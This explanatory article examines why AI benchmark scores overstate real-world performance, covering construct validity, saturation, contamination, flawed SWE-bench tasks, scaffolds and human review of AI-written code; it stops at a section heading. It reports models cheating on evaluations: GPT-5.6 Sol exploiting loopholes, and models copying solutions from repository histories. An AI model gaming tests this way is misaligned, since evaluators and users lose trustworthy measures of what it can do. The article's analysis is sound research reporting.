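# The gap between AI benchmark scores and real-world performance, and how far experts disagree about its size

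## What does a benchmark score claim, and what is the gap?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. The benchmark gap is the difference between what a model's score suggests it can do and what it achieves in real use. For example, SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problem reports ("issues") from open-source software projects, and a model that passes the tests on 300 of them scores 60%. That model may not resolve 60% of the issues that come up in real projects. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, found that the projects' own maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing fixes written by models from 2024 and 2025.

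The size of the gap matters for forecasting because people who use rising benchmark scores to predict when work will be automated will predict too early a date if models' real-world performance lags behind their scores. It matters for safety because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out, companies and governments rely partly on such tests when making decisions about releasing a model, and in biology especially, a high score on a written test does not show whether the model would help anyone do harm.

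### How a benchmark produces its number

Every SWE-bench task began as an ordinary bug report or request for a change. A developer wrote a fix (a "patch") with tests to check it, and the maintainers merged it into the project. The benchmark uses the code as it stood before the fix and keeps the tests aside.

To run the benchmark, an evaluator gives the model a prompt containing the issue and some instructions. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, supplies tools, memory and a loop so that the model can open files, run commands and try again. When the model submits its patch, an automatic grader marks it right or wrong, in this case by running the tests. The benchmark score is the share of tasks that pass.

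Each of these steps can vary more than the definition suggests. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found that each worded the prompt differently. Changes to the prompt and to the randomness of the answers moved one model's average score between 74% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. Scaffolds matter more, and on SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China. A score of 60% therefore describes a model combined with a scaffold and a set of testing choices, and a second evaluator may get a different score for the same model on the same benchmark.

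Elicitation is the work of prompting and equipping a model so that it performs as well as it can. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, fixes spurious failures, and then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Reviewers afterwards look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. Poor elicitation lowers the score, so the model may do better in real use than its score suggests. Overly strict grading can have the same effect. OpenAI has warned that tests from open-source projects sometimes reject valid solutions because developers wrote them to check one particular change. So a score can in principle understate or overstate real-world performance, though most of the argument is about overstatement.

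### What the number is evidence for

Strictly, a score of 60% means that one model, in one scaffold, passed the tests on 60% of the benchmark's tasks. People usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the model is good at software engineering. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks the inference into four parts: the phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim that the benchmark's creators base on the result. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The inference can fail at any of these points.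 One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on them would be a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

How often do benchmark makers check? Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers go through 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, and 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. A benchmark without such evidence may still be a good one. But for close to half of them the reader has to take the step from score to ability on trust. (The papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the review does not cover the more job-like benchmarks that have come out since.)

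Saturation is a separate problem, and it is easy to mix up with the gap. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number by comparing the best score *s*₁ with the fifth-best *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*, and saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

*SE* is the standard error of the difference, or the size of difference expected from noise. An index near 1 means that the top five models are indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. If the best model scores 80% on a 500-task benchmark and the fifth scores 75%, the standard error is about 12 points, *R* is 0.4 and the index is 0.85, which they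 class as high. With the full 500 tasks in the formula, the standard error falls to under 3 points and the index to 0.03, which they class as low.

That choice weakens their finding that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show saturation. When they checked the effect of switching from one version of the formula to the other, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less (a rank correlation of 0.92). It seems safe to say that saturation is common and far worse in some benchmarks than in others, but less safe to say that it affects nearly half of them.

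A high index can also arise when all the leading models are stuck at the same mediocre score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. When models do cluster near the maximum, they have more or less solved the task only if the test has construct validity. If it doesn't, their usefulness at work remains as uncertain as before.

### What "real-world performance" can mean

So far "real use" has stood for several different things, and people who disagree about the gap are often measuring different ones.

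The narrowest meaning is accepted work, or whether the people responsible for a job would accept what the model produced. For a patch, these people are the maintainers, and for a legal brief, it is the partner who has to sign it. This meaning is the closest to the benchmark because the model still does the task alone and only the judge changes.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with their other resources alone, such as a search engine, books and colleagues. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several incompatible uses of the word: the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) to the help that bad actors might get, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, to the improvement of one model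 version over another. RAND's broad sense is the useful one here, though the measured effect can also be zero or negative.

The standard way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the condition. Suppose 40 people want to repair a fault in a program. A coin toss decides who may use a model and who gets only the internet, and 20 land in each group. Twelve people with the model succeed, compared with eight without it, so the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. If the participants had chosen their own group, the more motivated or skilled might all have picked the model, and researchers could not have separated the model's effect from the effect of motivation or skill. Small trials also give imprecise estimates. With 20 people in each group, the uncertainty runs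 from roughly −10 to +50 points, so the model might have had no effect. It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI, because search engines now include AI answers and participants may use a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, singles out this problem.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) define the utility of an AI system as a person's capability after using it minus their capability before, and note that "before" can be read in two ways. The comparison can be between a person who has the model and the same person working unaided at the same moment, or between what the person can do after months of use and what they could do at the outset. A student might finish every exercise with an assistant, which is a large gain on the first comparison, and still fail the exam without it. Mondal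 and Bhardwaj collect 28 cases in which good scores went with poor outcomes. These cases show that this can happen, but not how often, and some involve systems that are not generative AI, such as a hospital's sepsis alarm.

In the widest sense, real-world performance means the effect on the output of a firm or a whole society, such as products shipped, patients treated or economic growth. This effect also depends on the rest of the process. If coding takes a fifth of the time a company needs for a release, a model that doubles coding speed shortens the release by a tenth. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports from the institute's own polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, and treats the link from capability scores to economic effects as an open question.

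A model can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with it. In early 2025, when the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues without help, METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without. Conversely, a model that gets half its attempts wrong may still be a great help to someone who can quickly spot the wrong ones. There is therefore no single benchmark gap, and an estimate of its size means little unless it specifies the kind of performance.

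### Ways to state its size

Even when people mean the same thing by performance, they state the gap in different units, and the choice of unit can determine whether the gap appears to shrink. The simplest unit is percentage points. If a model scores 60% on a benchmark and people accept 30% of its work, the gap is 30 points. Expressed as a ratio, the score is twice the accepted share. The gap can also be stated as a delay, which is the time between models reaching some level on the benchmark and reaching the same level in real use.

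The following figures are invented. The benchmark score rises by 15 points a year until it nears its maximum, and the accepted share follows exactly two years behind.

| Year | Benchmark score | Accepted share | Gap in points | Ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 30 | 2.0 | 24 months |
| 2 | 75% | 45% | 30 | 1.7 | 24 months |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | 30 | 1.5 | 24 months |
| 4 | 95% | 75% | 20 | 1.3 | 24 months |

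The delay stays constant, but the ratio falls every year. The gap in points holds steady until the fourth year, when it drops only because the benchmark score can't rise past its maximum. On a nearly saturated benchmark, we should therefore expect the gap in points to close whether or not models are getting more useful.

A different kind of ratio uses the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR first times human experts on each task. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

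*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β at 0.88, a model succeeds on about 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and a tenth of tasks that take 24 hours of work. Its 80% horizon is only about 25 minutes. (Bengio and colleagues give nearly the same pair of figures for the strongest systems they cover.)

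The figure measures task difficulty. It does not measure how long a model can work alone, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page of current measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and it always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest inconsistently.

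Horizon estimates also have wide margins of error, usually a factor of about two in each direction, according to a January note by METR (2026) on the measure's limits. METR also reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by sight. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its web page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Horizons let us convert a ratio into a delay. In its study with maintainers, METR estimated that the automatic grader overstated the horizon of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly sevenfold, or about 2.8 doublings. The delay is about 20 months if horizons double every seven months, as the 2025 paper found for the period since 2019, and about 11 months if they double every four. Both figures assume that the horizon for accepted work grows as fast as the horizon for passing tests, and METR's data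 were too noisy to tell whether it does.

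## Why do benchmarks leave out what makes real work hard?

A high benchmark score can mislead because the tasks lack something that makes real work hard, or because the score is wrong even for those tasks. Evaluators can correct a wrong score by fixing the tests or tightening the rules. Adding the missing difficulty is harder, because designers left much of it out on purpose. They needed a benchmark that was cheap to run, gave similar results each time, and let them compare dozens of models.

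### What the tasks leave out

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that have easily graded answers and that human experts can do within several hours. Each of these restrictions makes the benchmark more practical but also makes its tasks less like a real job.

The need for easy grading probably keeps more of real work out of benchmarks than anything else does. If a program has to mark the answers, designers must choose tasks that a program can mark, and the score leaves out any quality that nobody has written a check for. Only 1.8% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied on human ratings alone. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article about the results of a forecasting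 survey. The first draft had no graphs or links and skipped some of the survey's questions. Two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, fixed the graphs and links, but the article still had stilted prose, unexplained terms and many inaccuracies, and the researcher decided he would rather rewrite it from scratch. A program could easily have checked for graphs and links, but it would have had much more trouble detecting that the draft's explanation for one of the forecasters' errors had no evidence behind it. Software has the same problem in a milder form, which is one reason METR found maintainers rejecting patches that had passed the tests.

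Benchmark tasks also tend to come with all the context they require. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from a wide range of occupations, the model receives the assignment and the necessary documents and returns a finished document. An employee with the same assignment may first have to work out which documents matter, who has the latest version and what the client disliked last time. Models can get surprisingly far when they don't have to find out such things themselves. MirrorCode, a benchmark developed by Epoch AI and METR, requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, so it can try any input and see the correct output. Very few jobs provide such a copy of the finished product. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski reported that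 models had rebuilt a program originally written in about 16,000 lines of code. He guessed, very tentatively, that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

Benchmark designers also fix the goal in advance, whereas at work, choosing the goal and deciding when to stop are often part of the job. Nicholas Carlini ran an experiment for Anthropic in which AI wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped more or less on gut feeling, once progress had stalled and attempts to optimise the compiler were introducing bugs. The experiment's success depends on whether the compiler only had to work or also had to produce code as efficient as an established compiler's. A benchmark designer has to decide this before the test, so the benchmark can't test whether the model would have decided it sensibly.

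Mistakes on a benchmark have no consequence beyond the lost point. Suppose two models each complete 90 out of 100 bookkeeping tasks, but one leaves the other ten unfinished and the other pays ten wrong suppliers. They get the same score, but no company would treat them as equally useful. The Epoch researcher had a near miss of this kind when he asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to copy an article into Substack, the newsletter's publishing platform. The agent made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled draft to more than ten thousand subscribers. He stepped in, and the draft was not sent. A benchmark would have counted the run as one failure whether or not the agent had pressed the button. In real use, somebody has to watch for such mistakes, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

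Usually nobody else acts during a benchmark task either. While a model works on a SWE-bench issue, no colleague edits the same file, no reviewer asks for a different approach, and the user who reported the bug can't answer questions. Some benchmarks do include another party, such as tau-bench, where a second language model plays the user. But Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can have a sizable effect on the score. Designers may avoid such arrangements partly because each extra participant adds variation unrelated to the model being tested.

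Finally, most benchmark tasks are short, since long ones cost more to write and run. Length matters because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time and can never recover from a mistake will complete 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of hundred-step tasks. Models catch some of their own mistakes, so the real decline should be gentler, but a benchmark of ten-step tasks can't measure how much gentler. The MirrorCode result suggests that a model can complete long tasks if it can keep checking its work against a precise target.

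These examples show that the omissions can matter, but not how much each contributes to the gap. Real tasks usually combine several of the omitted difficulties. In its 2025 paper on time horizons, METR rated its own tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones.

### Why designers built them this way

In 2025, Ho and Denain of Epoch AI offered a historical explanation. Around 2016, language model researchers tended not to think of their models as systems that could do economically useful work. They needed a way to tell weak models apart, and cheap, simple stand-ins for real tasks were good enough for that. Models then improved faster than the researchers had expected, leaving the field with tests that were never meant to predict usefulness at work.

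Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with some knowledge of the world, fit this account well. In the Epoch AI discussion, Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking team, recalled a list of five conditions for the arrival of artificial general intelligence that included a sufficient score on these schemas. Models have since more or less saturated them. Adamczewski doubted that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped there. Burnham thought that fluent language alone, even without precise reasoning, would still have been one of the decade's major technologies. They therefore disagree about how misleading the old benchmark was, since in Burnham's view it did point to something of great practical value.

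This explanation works less well for recent benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that GDPval took the work of hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars, and its designers set out to measure useful work. Yet Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe its tasks, and those of two similar benchmarks, as well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but do not think high scores would mean AI could take over whole professions. One reason even well-funded designers who aim to measure useful work leave out so much is that developers want to run evaluations quickly and often, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end. Adamczewski suspects that much of the complexity of long real-world tasks may not fit into a benchmark at all.

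In the article on classic reasoning benchmarks, Burnham advises giving up at least one ingredient of the recipe. Designers could use images as well as text, set longer tasks, have people grade the answers, or pose problems that human experts can't solve. Each option takes more time and money. Human grading has precedent, since people in many professions already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants.

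### How training can widen the gap

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to produce high-scoring attempts more often. This requires a huge number of scores, so it works best when a program can do the grading. Automatic grading therefore makes a task suitable for training as well as for benchmarks.

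As a result, training can widen the benchmark gap even if the developer never uses the benchmark itself. In a hypothetical job, a program can check half of the work and only a person can judge the rest. At first, a model does 50% of the checkable work and 40% of the rest well, or 45% of the whole job. After a year of training, it does 90% of the checkable work and 50% of the rest well, or 70% of the whole job. The model has become far more useful, but its score on a benchmark of checkable tasks, which rose from 50% to 90%, now overstates the share of the job it does well by 20 points instead of 5.

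Whether this happens in practice depends on how far skills carry over from checkable tasks to other work. Epoch AI says writing is hard to train because good writing is hard to define, and that extra reasoning seems to help models less with writing than with mathematics. That fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the same article also gives a commercial reason for slow progress. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs that pay roughly half as much, so developers have more to gain from improving coding.

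There is also some evidence that skills carry over. Burnham finds coding agents useful on many tasks that don't obviously resemble those in benchmarks. But he adds that AI companies may be training on far more kinds of tasks than outsiders can see. If so, the agents' usefulness reflects broad training more than an ability to generalise, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

### Contamination and broken tasks

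The problems described so far would exist even if benchmarks were scored perfectly. Actual scores also have faults, some of which inflate the result and some of which deflate it.

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or solutions were in a model's training data. Contamination inflates scores because the model can recall answers instead of working them out. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 probed three other models for what they remembered. GPT-5 had 15 turns for each task and could change its approach between turns. All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement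 for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's identification number.

A model may be able to recall a solution when questioned without having relied on memory during the test. OpenAI's evidence that models do rely on memory during the test comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, from the website-building toolkit Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had probably appeared around Django 4.1, then added it. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds to a typical score.

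Older coding benchmarks had similar trouble. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. They found differences of 32% to 62.5% on two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Memorization may not explain all of this difference, since problems that appear often in training data may also be easier. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue to publish scores at product launches, with footnotes that mention memorization.

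Defective tasks more often push scores down. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution need not have. One task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem statement never mentions, so that a fix with a differently named function fails.
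- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the problem statement did not request. One task comes from a developer's patch that fixed three related bugs. The model sees a description of only one of them, but its patch has to pass the tests for all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other flaws.

OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that models had failed, so the 59.4% defect rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks have serious flaws. If nobody could pass any of these, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. The flawed tasks therefore probably explain some of that apparent plateau in AI progress. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

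OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. According to Ganhotra, five engineers had reviewed each task that OpenAI flagged as suspicious. He also reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that failed every broken task could score no higher than about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of them, either because many "broken" tasks can still be passed or because the model had access to information that it shouldn't have had. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores without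 the broken ones.

Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and it now marks the first version as old in the list of benchmarks behind its capability index. If a reference answer is wrong, the grader will mark a correct solution wrong, and the score will be too low.

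OpenAI's audit gives a reason to doubt that errors in opposite directions roughly cancel out. If a test requires a function name that the problem statement doesn't mention, a model working only from the statement will fail, but a model that has memorized the original fix can pass. The stricter and more arbitrary the test, the greater the advantage of having seen the answer. Once the leading models have solved most of the sound tasks, further gains have to come largely from the flawed ones, where memorization helps most. OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training.

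### The test set-up and cheating

A poor scaffold makes a model score below its ability, while one that the developer has tuned to a particular benchmark may produce better results than users will see. The effect can be much larger than the swings that Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified. In September 2026, on the day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of game-like puzzles, using its standard scaffold. The model scored 99.9% with a scaffold that used features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context, the information it has in view as it works. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

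Those two scores serve different purposes. Epoch AI recommends a standardised scaffold for comparing models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, for finding out how much the best systems can do. A score can mislead when people use it for the other purpose. An evaluator who tailors the scaffold to each model may also end up tuning it to the benchmark.

Even the company that hosts a model can affect its score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a test in which Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond through different hosts. The model scored around 80% on some hosts and below 40% on others. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and some returned empty or truncated answers. Epoch counted an answer as a failure if errors persisted after several attempts. Such faults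 nearly always lower scores, and they affect new models most, just when interest in their results is greatest.

Unlike contamination, cheating can also happen during the test itself, when a model finds the answer or a way around the task. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment mistakenly included the project's complete history, with changes made after the bug report, and the model read the solutions there. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

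METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct, its agent harness. It normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval that the trade publication R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because excluding the runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

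The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which amounts to four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of rule is worth about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as success clearly inflates the result. Counting it as failure may deflate it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had not been there. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. (OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, because METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation.)

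### What systematic reviews have found

A list of failures can make a whole field look worse than it is, because people don't write exposés about benchmarks that work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) doesn't solve this problem, because it covers around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were selected for criticising benchmarking practice. To estimate how common the faults are, we need a study that selects benchmarks without knowing whether they are any good.

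Bean and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for the word "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". This left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened out those that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522, and expert reviewers settled on the final 445. The reviewers filled in a questionnaire on what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its makers chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed.

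They also found weaknesses other than the lack of realistic tasks. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning their makers used whatever data was easily available. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the rest often can't tell whether chance could explain one model's lead over another.

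These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This moderate agreement suggests that many of the judgements were close calls, but the broad pattern would hold even with a fair amount of disagreement.

Reading papers shows how carefully people built their benchmarks, but not what the benchmarks measure. To study that, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, analyzed the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 17 were presented as measuring capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 as measuring aspects of safety such as bias and refusal. The researchers borrowed two ideas from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing should agree, and discriminant validity means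 that tests of different things should agree less.

To measure agreement, Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that two benchmarks rank five models identically except that they swap the top two. Then Σ*d*² is 2, and ρ is 0.9. Identical rankings would give 1 and exactly opposite rankings −1. The researchers averaged the correlations for pairs of benchmarks with the same stated subject and compared them with the average for pairs with different subjects.

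They also looked at individual answers, with a model from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability θ of whoever takes the test and the difficulty *b* of the question:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

For each pair of benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the researchers hid 20% of the results and tried to predict them in two ways. One method gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict the hidden results no better than a single one, the two benchmarks are probably not measuring different things.

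Model rankings on capability benchmarks often agreed as strongly across subjects as within them, so a benchmark labelled "reasoning" may add little information to one labelled "knowledge". Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more with each other than benchmarks on the same subject did. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

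Two sound safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because "bias" covers many things and each test may measure a different part of it. Strong agreement among capability benchmarks could mean that the labels are arbitrary or that models have a general ability that helps with everything. The choice of models may also have raised all the correlations, since they ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and very large models tend to beat very small ones on almost any test. The study left out benchmarks that take more than one exchange with the model or require human graders. It compared benchmarks only with one another, so it doesn't show how well any of them predicts performance at work.

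### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

Defenders of benchmarks can accept nearly all of this and reply that people mostly use scores to compare models, which works even if the absolute scores don't mean much. A benchmark that overstates every model's ability by the same amount still ranks the models correctly.

According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied how they drove progress despite their faults. Part of the explanation may be that benchmarks help researchers rank models. In 2012, a neural network with eight layers beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and set off the boom in deep learning. Its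 lead was enough to justify switching to it, even though researchers didn't know how accurate it would be on pictures outside the benchmark.

Desai and colleagues' results give this reply some support. If capability benchmarks on different subjects rank models in much the same order, that order doesn't depend heavily on the flaws of any one benchmark. Epoch AI uses this agreement in its capability index, which combines scores from 59 benchmarks to place 264 models on a single scale.

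A faulty benchmark can still rank models correctly, but its faults must affect all the models about equally. If 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were unfair, a model that solved 80% of the 418 sound tasks and none of the unfair ones would score 67%, and one that solved 76% of the sound tasks and none of the unfair ones would score 64%. Both scores would be too low but in the right order. If the weaker model also passed 31 of the unfair tasks from memory, its score would rise to 70% and it would overtake the better model. Scaffolds tuned to one developer's models, faulty hosting and cheating can also put models in the wrong order, particularly when the leading models are only a few points apart.

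Averaging over many benchmarks reduces errors peculiar to one of them, but it doesn't correct for what they all leave out. Most use mainly short, self-contained tasks that a program can grade. If one model is better than another at such tasks but more careless about what it publishes, adding another benchmark of the same type won't reveal the carelessness.

Ranking models also leaves many practical questions open. A company choosing between two models may need only their order, but to decide whether to let either work unsupervised, it needs to know how often the model fails and how badly. A government worried about misuse has a similar need. Burnham would answer that benchmarks can help even here if people don't expect too much of them. He argues that a high score is good evidence that a model can do other tasks very similar to those in the benchmark, unless the developer trained on the test.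 GPQA wasn't meant to measure how much a model would help a working scientist. Adamczewski agrees in principle but finds it hard to decide which tasks are similar enough. He says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy and society much more than such models did.

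## What happens when people, not automatic tests, judge the work?

One way to measure what an automatic grader misses is to have a person judge the same work. If a reviewer rejects a patch that passed the tests, the difference can't be due to the task or the model, because both are the same. METR has run two such studies on AI-written code. Evidence from outside programming is more limited, but it includes two AI research projects that agents carried out almost entirely by themselves.

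### Working code that was not ready to use

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold and graded the results with the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. The model, which couldn't see those tests, passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

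METR's researchers also read 15 of the solutions and judged that the project couldn't merge any of them without substantial extra work. Eleven had already failed the tests, so the four that passed are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other defects, such as verbose or brittle code. One of the four didn't perform its main function correctly. Most of these faults were about as common among the eleven that had failed. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that passing the tests is a poor guide to quality in areas the tests don't cover.

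A solution that nobody could merge as it stood might still have been useful. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four passing solutions, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a typical task. It called these estimates very rough. A developer would also have to instruct the model and check its work.

The tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's ordinary task set, so a 38% pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is roughly as expected. The human reviewers had requirements that the tests didn't check. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules, and METR notes that agents may do better where standards are looser. For example, missing documentation hardly matters in a script that an analyst needs for a single afternoon.

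### The study with maintainers

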